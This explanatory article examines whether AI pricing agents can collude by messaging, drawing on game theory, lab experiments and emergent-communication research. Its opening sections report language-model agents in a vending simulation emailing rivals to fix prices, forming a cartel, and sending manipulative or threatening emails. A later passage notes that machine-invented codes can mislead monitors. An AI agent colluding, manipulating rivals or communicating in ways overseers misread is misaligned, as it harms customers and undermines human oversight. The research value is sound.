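# Can AI agents talk their way into cooperation that nobody programmed, and who is responsible if they do?

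## What does it mean for agents to cooperate by communicating when nobody programmed it?

Firms leave a growing share of their pricing, bidding and purchasing to software agents. An agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and in most recent research it uses a trained neural network to choose them. When the agents of rival firms interact repeatedly in the same market, they sometimes settle into behavior that earns all the firms more than competition would. If that behavior is charging high prices, economists call it collusion, and customers pay more. Much of the research is on agents that can only observe one another's prices. Agents that can also send each other messages might use them to cooperate in ways that no person asked for. Nearly all of the evidence on whether they do comes from simulated markets.

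Suppose two AI agents sell the same product. Each has an operator, the firm that deploys the agent and profits from what it does. Each operator has given its agent a single instruction, to maximise profit. The agents post new prices every morning, and before they do, either can send the other a line of text. The instruction doesn't mention these messages. Some weeks later, both agents are posting the same high price, and a short message passes between them each day before they post it.

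Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by the company Andon Labs, comes close to this. Usually four language-model agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They set their own prices, can email one another privately, and are scored only on their own profit. They are told to run the business profitably, with no particular method encouraged or forbidden. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 of the emails in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. In one, an agent named Charlie Downs, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote to a rival running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro about "coordinating pricing to keep margins healthy for everyone", and suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

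Collusive emails were uncommon. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the corpus as misaligned, a label that also covers false claims, manipulation and threats. Collusion made up about a fifth of those emails, or less than 3% of the total. Still, some of the talk led to action. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), three agents in the same environment formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one of them discovered that another was undercutting the cartel's prices.

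### The sellers' dilemma

The temptation that broke up the Triumvirate can be measured in a simple market where two sellers each choose between a competitive price and a cartel price. When both sellers charge the competitive price, neither can gain by changing its price alone (economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium). The cartel price maximises their joint profit. A seller that charges the competitive price while its rival charges the cartel price undercuts the rival and takes most of the customers.

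| | Seller B holds the cartel price | Seller B charges the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A holds the cartel price | A earns 15, B earns 15 | A earns 4, B earns 22 |
| Seller A charges the competitive price | A earns 22, B earns 4 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns more that day by charging the lower price. A earns 22 instead of 15 if B charges the higher price, and 10 instead of 4 if B charges the lower one. The same holds for B, so both charge the lower, competitive price and earn 10, although each could have earned 15 if both had charged the higher price. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the parties gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other.

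When sellers set prices repeatedly, an undercutter gains 7 today but loses 5 on each later day that its rival responds by charging the competitive price. Two such days outweigh the gain, at least for a seller that values next week's profit about as much as today's. A response by rivals that makes undercutting unprofitable is called enforcement. Messages do not change any of the figures in the table, so it is not obvious that they would help sellers cooperate.

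Experiments seldom end at exactly 10 or exactly 15, and researchers therefore report where an outcome lies between the two. The usual measure is a collusion index:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If the competitive profit is 10 and the cartel profit is 15, an average profit of 13 gives (13 − 10) / (15 − 10) = 0.6, where zero is the competitive level and one is the cartel level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, called this measure average profit gain and found values between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of simple learning programs in a simulated market. Other researchers put prices into the formula instead of profits, which can give a very different result. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested a small untrained language model whose price index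 was about 13, far above the cartel level, but it earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

The index measures where an outcome falls between competition and a cartel, but not what produced it. Two sellers average 13 each if they hold the cartel price on three days out of five and compete on the other two. They also average 13 if they take turns undercutting each other, earning 22 one day and 4 the next. The index is 0.6 in both cases. To learn whether anything keeps prices high, one has to know what would happen after a price cut. Tran and Yu test this by forcing one agent to cut its price in a copy of the running market and comparing the rival's behaviour in the two versions.

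### How the agents choose

A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the market and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has paid. The simplest kind, and the one that Calvano and colleagues studied, is the Q-learner. It keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action, each entry being an estimate of all the profit that will follow. With two firms, 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table has 3,375 entries. Mostly the program picks the action with the highest entry; now and then it tries one at random, since it cannot otherwise find out what the neglected actions are worth. After each period it corrects the entry it has just used:

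new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.15, the weight on the future δ is 0.95, and the entry for undercutting starts at 300, the value of earning 15 a day forever at that δ. The program undercuts, earns 22, and enters a price war worth 200 (10 a day forever). The entry falls to 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (22 + 0.95 × 200) = 286.8, so holding the cartel price now looks better.

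A deep reinforcement learner replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in recent prices and any message received, and outputs a value or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high profit become more likely, and what the network learns at one set of prices carries over to similar ones. If the agent has a message box, sending a message is another action. A message earns nothing by itself, so any credit it gets comes from the prices that follow it. It therefore matters a good deal how much later profit the training counts. When Tran and Yu credited each price with later profits as well as that day's, some of their agents learned to respond to a rival's price cuts in a way that made cutting unprofitable. When they counted only that day's profit, the agents settled near the competitive price and ignored the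 rival.

A language-model agent gets most of its training before it enters a market. The developer, the company or laboratory that trains the model, first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The weights usually stay fixed in the market, so the agent can retain what it learns there only through the text it reads. That text can be short. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the model receives a standing instruction each period to maximise long-run profit, a table of the last 20 periods with all four firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and two notes it wrote the period before. It returns a price, a plan of at most 40 words and an "insight" of at most 40 words. No other firm sees the notes, which serve only as memory.

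Such an agent doesn't need long training in the market. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which is one reason sceptics doubted that any firm would use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents into much the same market and told them in everyday words to maximise long-term profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The two kinds of agent also overlap, since a language model can be trained further by reinforcement in the market itself, as Tran and Yu did.

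### Tacit and explicit collusion

The Q-learners kept prices high by reacting to one another's prices, without ever sending a message. When Calvano and colleagues examined what followed a price cut, they found a period of punishment and then a gradual return to the earlier prices. This is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another without exchanging messages. In explicit collusion, messages about prices or plans help keep prices there. As Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion*, both kinds usually depend on firms watching one another and punishing deviations, so being able to send messages does not remove the need for enforcement.

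This distinction matters because competition law has mostly targeted explicit agreements, traditionally pictured as merchants conspiring in a tavern. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth remarks that algorithms "definitely are not having drinks with each other". That is true of programs that see only prices, but it is less reassuring when programs can email each other.

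By the definitions above, collusion is explicit if a message helps bring it about, however vague the wording. Emails that signal coordination without naming terms therefore count as explicit collusion, although Li and colleagues call them "tacit collusion". Some high prices involve neither kind of collusion. The untrained model with the price index of 13, for example, did not respond to its rival. Roth, Natalie Collina and three colleagues also proved, as Quanta Magazine describes, that a seller that draws its prices at random from fixed probabilities, and so cannot threaten anyone, can still lead a well-behaved learning algorithm to charge high prices, and that neither side then has a reason to change.

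### What a designer may leave open

Cooperation by message requires four separate things: a channel, meanings for the messages, a decision to use them, and the goal of cooperating. People who build or deploy agents can supply these to varying degrees.

A channel is any means by which one agent's output reaches another and can carry information. Email in Vending-Bench Arena is a channel the designers built on purpose. Fish and colleagues built none, and their agents could affect one another only through the prices they set.

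Messages also need a protocol to give them meaning, which is a shared pattern of use that determines which message an agent sends when, and what the receiver does after reading it. A language-model agent gets most of this from its developer, so the rival could understand the sentence about $2.50 before either agent had sold a bag of chips. By contrast, if two reinforcement learners can send only four blank symbols, those symbols mean nothing until the learners' own behaviour gives them a meaning.

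Designers can also influence whether agents use the channel to cooperate. An experimenter may require a message every round, suggest that the agents discuss prices, or provide a message box without saying how to use it. A designer can separately supply the goal of cooperating, by rewarding agents for their joint profit or telling them to form a cartel. An agent told to maximise its own profit has no such goal, so any cooperation has to arise because it is profitable.

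Whether cooperation is "not programmed" depends on which of the four elements (channel, meaning, decision and goal) the designers left open. In the vending simulation, the designers supplied the channel and the models' developers had supplied the meaning, but the decision and the goal were open. When two deep reinforcement learners earn separate profits and exchange symbols with no preset meaning, the meaning is open too, so cooperation would be more surprising. If an experimenter orders the agents to negotiate a common price, very little is left open. "Nobody" also needs specifying, because the operator who writes the instructions, the developer who trains the model and the platform that provides the mailbox may be three different firms.

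The goal is the hardest of the four to define, because an instruction can favour cooperation without mentioning it. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. An operator could write either prompt without thinking it was wrong, yet both produced prices above the competitive level, and under the first the sellers earned almost as much as a single monopolist would.

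Training can influence the outcome just as unobtrusively. Tran and Yu trained one small model to pursue its own profit against three kinds of rival. Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup near the competitive price. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to hold roughly the cartel price. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs the resulting agent could enforce a cartel with a copy of itself. Nobody asked for collusion in any of these cases, but whoever chose the training partner had a large influence on whether it appeared. Fish and colleagues adopt a definition of algorithmic collusion as outcomes above the competitive level that arise "without human design to produce those outcomes". That definition depends on what people intended, whereas the list of four depends on what they built, which is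 usually easier to establish.

### Where the question came from

Research on automated pricing goes back to studies of electronic commerce in 1999, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). For most of the time since, it has focused on programs that react to prices. Lawyers took it up in the 2010s. Harrington (2018) gave the standard version of their problem, in which managers of rival firms independently adopt learning programs to set prices, and the programs come to collude even though the managers have agreed on nothing.

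Many legal scholars assumed that algorithms would easily learn to collude. Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, disagreed. Computer scientists working on cooperation between algorithms, and economists running market experiments with people, had both found tacit coordination slow and far from inevitable. The experiments with people also indicated that exchanging information is vital to collusion once a market has more than two firms. Schwalbe noted recent work in which algorithms learned to communicate, "albeit in somewhat limited ways", and concluded that algorithmic collusion was not a particularly relevant concern at the time. The working-paper version added that competition authorities would do better to spend their limited resources on dominant online platforms.

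This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2018. The French and German competition authorities were also cautious. In a 2019 joint report, summarised in the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Autorite de la Concurrence and Bundeskartellamt Report on Algorithms and Competition* (2020), they thought it too early to tell whether algorithms could reach a kind of communication. Two years after that report, Dorner still listed communication among the obstacles to cooperation between AI systems, because it might need some established common footing. Language models have since removed that obstacle because they already share a human language, and emails like the one about $2.50 show that Schwalbe's remark about limited ways is out of date.

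Schwalbe's claim about the number of firms has held up better, though the threshold looks too low. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion among their Q-learners, which exchanged no messages, weakened as competitors were added but remained substantial with three or four. The language-model sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), also without messages, behaved similarly. In representative runs, three sellers reached stable prices by period 196 and four by period 531, while five had not after 1,000 periods. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, directly compared markets of human subjects with and without talk. They found that talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, and raised them most in medium-sized industries.

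## Why would talk help when promises cannot be enforced?

It isn't obvious why talking raised profits in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, because nothing held the sellers to what they promised one another. Real cartels are in the same position, because no court will enforce a contract to fix prices. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and do not directly change anyone's payoff.

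When sellers meet only once, cheap talk should make no difference. Suppose that in the two-seller market from the first section, B writes to A that it will hold the cartel price. A earns more at the competitive price whatever B does, so believing the message gives A no reason to hold the cartel price too.

### When the cartel price can last

Sellers who meet every day can respond tomorrow to what happened today. Suppose both follow a simple rule: hold the cartel price until someone undercuts, then charge the competitive price forever. As before, δ is the weight on tomorrow's profit relative to today's, which economists call the discount factor. A seller that keeps to the rule earns 15 a day, which is worth

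15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns 22 once and 10 on every later day, which is worth

22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the rule is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (22 − 15) / (22 − 10) = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

The 12 is the undercutter's one-day gain of 7 plus the 5 a day that it loses in the price war.

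This condition does not depend on messages. If δ is below 0.58, the threat of a price war is too weak to make sellers keep a promise to hold the price, and if δ is above 0.58, they could in principle hold it without communicating. Fonseca and Normann note that a repeated market often has the same stable outcomes with and without talk, which makes it strange that competition law treats talk as decisive.

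### Too many stable outcomes

The condition does not determine which outcome the sellers will reach. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, point to the folk theorem: if players are patient enough and can observe one another, a great many patterns of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to depart from them. Here are four such equilibria from the two-seller market, each backed by the threat of competitive prices forever after any departure.

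| Pattern | A's average profit | B's average profit | Stable if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always charge the competitive price | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The sellers take turns undercutting | 13 | 13 | 0.50 |
| Both always hold the cartel price | 15 | 15 | 0.58 |
| Both hold the cartel price, but A undercuts every third day | 17.3 | 11.3 | 0.89 |

At a δ of 0.95, all four patterns are stable, and so is the mirror image of the last, in which B undercuts every third day. A likes the last pattern best, and B likes its mirror image best. Because competition is also stable, the sellers can get stuck competing even though both would prefer a different pattern.

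Leaving competition is also risky for whoever moves first. Suppose δ is 0.65 and A is choosing between the rule above and competing every day. If B follows the rule, A earns 42.9 in total by following it too and 40.6 by competing. If B competes, A earns 22.6 by following the rule and 28.6 by competing. A therefore has to be at least 72% sure that B will follow the rule before cooperation is worth trying. A message that raised A's confidence from 50% to 80% would change A's choice without changing any payoff. At a δ of 0.95 the required confidence is only about 6%, so reassurance matters most when the sellers are only just patient enough to cooperate.

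Economists call a plan risk-dominant if it does better against a rival who is equally likely to choose either plan. In this market, competing is risk-dominant when δ is below 0.72. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists as a known result that programs learning independently, with some randomness in their choices, end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one most profitable for everyone. So when δ is between 0.58 and 0.72, two such programs might well compete even though a cartel is possible, and a communication channel could help them form one.

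### How much difference talk makes to people

Equilibrium theory can identify the stable outcomes but doesn't explain how firms get from one to another. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) gives this as the reason for studying the question in a laboratory.

Fonseca and Normann had 168 students play sellers in markets of two, four, six or eight. Each period, every seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The cheapest seller served all 300 simulated customers, and sellers who tied for cheapest split them. Sellers had no costs. In most groups, they first played 29 periods in silence, then 24 more in which they could type messages to one another for a minute before setting prices. They knew that after period 20 of each phase there was a 5/6 chance of another period.

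In this market the competitive price is 0 or 1. With n sellers, a seller that undercuts the others multiplies its profit by almost n for one period and earns nothing afterwards, so the threshold for δ is (n − 1)/n.

| Sellers | Threshold for δ | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

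All 24 of these groups charged more once they could talk. The row for eight sellers doesn't fit the theory well. If the 5/6 chance of continuing is read as the discount factor, 0.83 is too low for eight sellers to sustain any cartel, yet they averaged 55. This may be partly because the first 20 periods were certain to happen. If that doesn't fully explain it, something besides the fear of a price war was keeping sellers from undercutting each other.

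Talk also had a lasting effect. In six further markets of four sellers, the students could talk at first and then lost the chat window. Prices averaged 89.0 while they could talk and 67.0 afterwards, compared with 6.0 in the four-seller markets that had not yet talked. Four sellers who stayed silent through both phases averaged under 6 in each, so practice alone does not explain the high prices after talk ended. If agents behave the same way, closing a channel after they have used it may not bring prices back down.

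The finding that medium-sized markets gained most from talk may apply only to this design. *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports an experiment in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Once the sellers could talk, the number of firms made no significant difference, so the gain from talking kept growing from two firms to six.

### What the sellers talked about

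The sellers mostly used messages to agree on a single price. In 14 of the 24 markets, every seller charged exactly 100 in the first period with messages, often after a short exchange in which one proposed 100 and the others agreed. Without messages, no market sold at 100 after the fifth period, not even those with two sellers. In five markets, the sellers agreed to take turns charging 99 while everyone else charged 100. Nobody ever broke one of these arrangements. A seller can propose taking turns in one sentence, but the idea would be hard to communicate through prices alone.

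The students also used messages to explain themselves. If one undercut triggers a permanent price war, a mistake or a misunderstanding is enough to end the cartel. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 cases in which somebody undercut a common price of 100, and in eight of them the group kept the price at 99 or above in the next period. One undercutter apologised and offered to make up for it by charging 100 next time while the other seller charged 99.

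Forgiveness can undermine cooperation, though. One group of eight held a price of 100 for twelve periods until one seller undercut the others. Another member threatened a price war, the seller apologised, and they all agreed to go back to 100. The same thing happened after the next two rounds of undercutting. By the time two members did drop their prices to zero, the threats had stopped being credible, and the group averaged 38.4 for the rest of the experiment.

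### Reports that nobody can check

In all these markets everyone could see who had undercut the others. Many real firms give discounts in private, and a rival sees only its own sales. Those can fall for other reasons, so a bad week doesn't prove that a competitor is cheating. Awaya and Krishna showed in 2016 how messages can help in this situation, even though they are cheap talk and nobody can verify them.

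The argument concerns two firms whose sales rise and fall together as long as both hold the cartel price, but much less closely if one has secretly cut it. Each period, each firm sets its price and sees its own sales, then both report at the same time whether their sales were high or low. The firms carry on if the reports match and start a price war if they differ. A firm that has held the price can predict its rival's report from its own sales, so telling the truth gives it the best chance of a match. If a firm has secretly cut its price, its own sales are a poor guide to its rival's, so a mismatch is more likely whatever it reports.

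Suppose, for example, that the reports match on 95% of days when both firms hold the price and on 60% after a secret cut. Suppose also that the profits in the two-seller table are daily averages, δ is 0.95, and the first mismatch starts a permanent price war. Holding the price is then worth about 251 to a firm, while cutting it secretly for one day is worth about 241, so the reports make cheating unprofitable. Awaya and Krishna later showed more generally that when each player's private information is noisy but strongly correlated under cooperation, some equilibrium with communication can do better than every equilibrium without it.

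Spector (2015) found another use for such reports, which remains even if the true sales figures later become public. After an unexpected swing in sales, firms that have exchanged reports can shift market share between them and rely less on price wars. A laboratory experiment in *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) compared the exchange of hard information, which the receiver can rely on as fact, with soft information, which it has to take on trust. Soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly.

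### Why believe a rival?

All of this assumes that sellers take each other's messages seriously, and in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason why perhaps they should not. Suppose A writes "let's both hold the cartel price". A wants B to believe this whether or not A means it. If A holds the price, A earns 15 that day when B believes the message and 4 when B doesn't. If A undercuts, A earns 22 instead of 10. Since A would send the same message in either case, B learns nothing from it about A's plan.

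*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) describes two tests that a message might have to pass. To pass the weaker one, the sender must want to do what the message proposes if it expects the other side to believe the message. Aumann also required that the sender want to be believed only when it is telling the truth. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in 1996 that no message in a collusion game could meet this second requirement, and that the requirement leads to unlikely predictions even in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating and neither gains by letting the other down.

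The proposal fails the weaker test in the one-day market, because A earns more by undercutting if B believes A. It passes in the repeated market with a δ of 0.95, where A's total is 300 if it does what it proposed and 212 if it undercuts. This is only because a price war would follow an undercut. Cooper and Kühn conclude that a proposal to charge high prices is credible only if it comes with a plan for punishing whoever breaks it. Aumann's point still stands in one respect, because B cannot be certain that A sees keeping its word as sensible, even when the proposal passes the test and it is.

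### Which messages worked

Cooper and Kühn tested this on 346 students with a two-period game. In the first period, two players who both choose High earn 60 each. A player who cheats by choosing Medium earns 114, and the other loses 24. In the second period, players do best by matching each other's choice, and both earn 120 if they match on High, 90 on Medium or 30 on Low. Two honest players therefore end up with 180 each. A cheat ends up with 204 if the pair then settles on Medium, but only 144 if it settles on Low. Only the threat of Low makes cheating unprofitable, and carrying it out hurts both players.

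Each student played this game 20 times, with a new partner each time. After ten rounds without messages, only 4% were choosing High in the first period. Some students could then send a form suggesting what to choose in that period, and cooperation rose sharply before collapsing. Others could use a longer form to also say what should happen in the second period if someone broke the agreement. Such threats should have sustained cooperation, but the punishments these students proposed were too mild to make cheating unprofitable, and by the last round only 12% of them were choosing High.

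Among students who could chat freely before the first period, cooperation started high, fell for several rounds and then recovered, with 72% choosing High in the last round. Nearly every chat included a proposal, so proposals cannot explain why some students cheated and others didn't. Only 14% of conversations included an explicit threat to play Low, but these threats had by far the largest effect. Receiving one reduced the probability of cheating by about 26 percentage points, after allowing for whatever else the pair had said. Receiving a promise had no significant effect. People who made promises were about 19 points less likely to cheat, but that might only be because people who intend to cooperate are more willing to promise it.

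A last group could also chat between the two periods. Cooperation was higher than in any other group and never declined, even in later rounds, when cheating earned 35 points more on average than honesty. In theory, the extra chat should have undermined cooperation. Once someone has cheated, both players would gain by forgetting about it and choosing High, so they should agree to do so, and since everybody can foresee this, nobody should fear punishment. The students did punish less, with 65% still choosing High after being cheated, against 45% in the group that could talk only beforehand. Cooper and Kühn attribute the high cooperation to what the victims wrote. In 57% of the conversations that followed cheating, somebody told the cheat off, and in 48% somebody apologised.

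### A number or a conversation

AI agents may only be able to send each other messages much shorter than a sentence, so it matters how much a simple message can do. Harrington and colleagues had 242 students sell an identical product in a market where the competitive price was 54 or 55 and the cartel price was 102. In some groups sellers could not communicate, in others each seller could announce one non-binding price per period, and in a third set they could chat for a minute. These are the average prices in periods 21 to 40.

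| | No messages | Price announcements | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two sellers with different costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three identical sellers | 56.3 | 57.7 | not tested |
| Four identical sellers | not tested | 59.2 | 93.4 |

The average of 79.5 combines very different outcomes. Of the twelve pairs of identical sellers who could make announcements, five settled on high, identical prices and five stayed near the competitive price. With so few pairs, the difference between announcements and no communication was not statistically significant. Chat, by contrast, led to cooperation almost everywhere.

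Harrington and colleagues plausibly explain why announcements fail with three sellers. If seller 1 announces a high price, sellers 2 and 3 may each believe that seller 1 intends to charge it. But seller 2 cannot tell whether seller 3 believes it too, and one doubter is enough to make the attempt fail. In a chat, all the sellers can see each other agree. When two sellers have different costs, an equal split of the market is no longer the obvious arrangement, and a single number is not enough to propose both a price and market shares. Announcements may still work better outside the laboratory, since airlines, which differ far more than these sellers did, appear to have coordinated by announcing fares in advance.

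### From students to programs

The threshold applies to software more directly than the other results do. A person's patience is hard to measure, but a reinforcement learner's δ is a number the developer chooses. If the developer sets it to zero, no threat of a later price war can affect the agent, whatever messages it receives. A language-model agent has an instruction about long-term profit instead of a δ, and it is hard to know without testing how much weight the agent will give to next month's profit as a result.

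Pai and colleagues caution that even where δ is high enough, the folk theorem does not establish whether learning programs will find the strategies it allows. The students already shared a language and could work out from the rules what a price war would cost them. A reinforcement learner given a few symbols that have no preset meaning has to discover by trial and error both what a message means and what happens if it ignores one.

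Settling on a price, taking turns and comparing sales reports require no motive but profit, so programs could in principle use messages for all three. They could also use messages to make threats, provided the receiver expects the sender to carry them out. A language model can form that expectation by reading the threat. A reinforcement learner forms it only after being punished following similar messages, so someone must already have given up profit to punish it.

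The students who could talk after being cheated kept cooperating even when cheating would have earned them more, but an agent that cares only about profit loses nothing when a rival reproaches it. It is less clear whether promises would work on such an agent. Other experiments have linked promises to guilt and a dislike of lying, but Cooper and Kühn point out that their own result needs neither, because the students who made promises also faced punishment severe enough that cheating was not worth the risk. Language-model agents learned from text written by people, who apologise, bear grudges and sometimes keep their word at a loss, so they may reproduce some of this behaviour whether or not it is profitable.

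Aumann's objection probably applies more strongly to programs that learn than to people. Students may trust a stranger's message for a few rounds. But if agents that undercut send the same message as agents that cooperate, the message doesn't predict what the sender will do, and training will gradually remove a learning receiver's response to it.

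## Can learning agents invent a language, and do rivals use it honestly?

A receiver can't stop responding to a message it never responded to, so agents that start with meaningless symbols must first develop a code. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem in 1969, and researchers now call it the signalling game. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, rank it among the simplest and most common games in their field, which studies how agents develop communication in training when no designer fixes what the messages mean.

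### From blank signals to a code

The smallest signalling game has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose a sender sees whether tomorrow's demand will be strong or weak and sends either X or Y to a receiver. The receiver cannot see demand and orders a large or small stock. Both agents earn 1 if the order suits demand (large for strong, small for weak) and 0 otherwise. Strong and weak days are equally common.

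Each agent keeps a table of four estimates, which all start at zero. The sender estimates what each signal earns on each kind of day, and the receiver estimates what each order earns after each signal. An agent picks the option with the higher estimate, or picks at random if the two are equal. It then updates the estimate it just used with the Q-learner's rule, leaving out the term for future profit because each day is independent of the others.

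*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) uses the same rule for a larger game. With a learning rate α of 0.2, each update moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the reward. The first five rounds might go like this.

| Round | Demand | Signal | Order | Reward | Sender's estimate | Receiver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong | X | large | 1 | X on strong days: 0 → 0.2 | large after X: 0 → 0.2 |
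| 2 | weak | X | large | 0 | X on weak days: 0 → 0 | large after X: 0.2 → 0.16 |
| 3 | weak | Y | small | 1 | Y on weak days: 0 → 0.2 | small after Y: 0 → 0.2 |
| 4 | strong | X | large | 1 | X on strong days: 0.2 → 0.36 | large after X: 0.16 → 0.328 |
| 5 | weak | Y | small | 1 | Y on weak days: 0.2 → 0.36 | small after Y: 0.2 → 0.36 |

The first success is luck, since both agents are choosing at random, but it makes both slightly more likely to do the same again. In round 2 the sender still has no reason to prefer either signal on a weak day, and it tries X, which fails. In round 3 it happens to try Y, and the receiver happens to order a small stock. After that, neither agent has to choose between options with equal estimates, and each further success pushes the estimates closer to 1.

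X now means strong demand, in the sense that the sender sends it on strong days and the receiver orders a large stock when it reads X. A different first round could have produced the opposite code. With either code, the receiver always orders the right amount, whereas a receiver that ignores the signals does so only half the time.

### Messages between neural networks

Tables of this kind become unmanageable when the sender sees a photograph or has to combine several days of observations. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) were among the first to get deep neural networks to develop protocols in such tasks, and they compared two methods.

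Agents can learn to communicate by trial and error, as in the stock-ordering game, where an agent can judge its choice of message only by the reward it receives. They can also learn from corrections passed back through the communication channel. During training, each message is a real number sent directly from the sender's network to the receiver's. When the receiver makes an error, the training program calculates how a slightly different number would have reduced it and uses this correction, called a gradient, to adjust the sender's weights. After training, the agents round each number to 0 or 1, so only these two symbols pass between them.

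Foerster and colleagues based one of their tests on an old riddle about prisoners. Every day a warden brings one prisoner, chosen at random, into a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may also announce that everyone has now been in the room. They all go free if the announcement is correct and die if it is wrong. Prisoners can use the switch to pass on a single 0 or 1. With three prisoners, both methods found the best possible strategy within 5,000 training episodes. With four, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents without a switch.

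In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's using four one-bit messages. Agents trained with gradients worked out a binary code for the ten digits, while those that learned by trial and error failed altogether. In trial and error, a sender learns only the average reward for each message. Until the receiver attaches some meaning to the messages, they all earn the same average reward, so the sender has nothing to learn from. The stock-ordering pair got past this point by luck in three rounds, but lucky matches are much rarer when a code has to spread ten digits over four messages. Training with gradients doesn't depend on luck in the same way, because a gradient shows the direction in which each message should have changed.

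Rivals would normally have to rely on trial and error. Passing gradients between agents requires access to both networks during training, which Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* in effect turns the two agents into one large network. Firms that train their agents separately can't do this, and if they arranged to train them together, nobody could call the resulting cooperation unprogrammed. But Foerster and colleagues found that both methods worked better when the agents shared a single set of weights, and two firms could end up with agents like that without arranging it, by buying the same agent from one developer.

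Codes that networks invent can also be hard for people to interpret. In a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues published in 2017, the sender sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and sends one symbol to show the receiver which is the target. The photographs came from about 500 categories, and the agents learned to play well. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment in 2018, they also tested the trained agents on pairs of images of random noise, and the agents did almost as well. The symbols were probably based on a comparison of superficial features of the two images, such as brightness. Someone monitoring the channel who took the symbols for words like "dog" and "car" would have misread the messages.

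### Partners that ignore the channel

In all these tasks the agents shared a reward, so they had good reason to communicate, yet they often failed to learn to use the channel through trial and error. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain how this can happen in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If one action is best when there are no messages, the receiver should ignore a sender whose messages are still close to random.

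Suppose demand in the stock-ordering game is strong on nine days out of ten. A receiver that always orders a large stock is right 90% of the time. It should order a small stock after reading Y only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to send Y on a weak day as on a strong one. A sender that has just begun to favour Y on weak days is far below that ratio, so the receiver keeps ignoring it. The sender then gains nothing from favouring Y and may well drift back to sending signals at random. Training methods often make this worse because they reward some randomness to keep agents exploring.

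Eccles and colleagues added two biases to the training objective. A signalling bias encourages the sender to send different messages in different situations, and a listening bias encourages the receiver to act differently after different messages. Neither specifies what any symbol should mean. They tested the biases on two tasks, with 50 training runs for each combination. In one, the sender and receiver each saw a digit, and the receiver had to give the sum. In the other, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. The table shows how many runs produced useful communication, meaning that the agents got clearly more reward than they could have without it.

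| Added to training | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Both biases | 100% | 94% |

The biases help because a receiver can benefit from learning to read messages once they vary with what the sender sees, and a sender can benefit from learning to choose messages well once the receiver reacts to them. The resulting codes were often crude. In a typical Treasure Hunt run with both biases, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost of four tunnels. If it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three.

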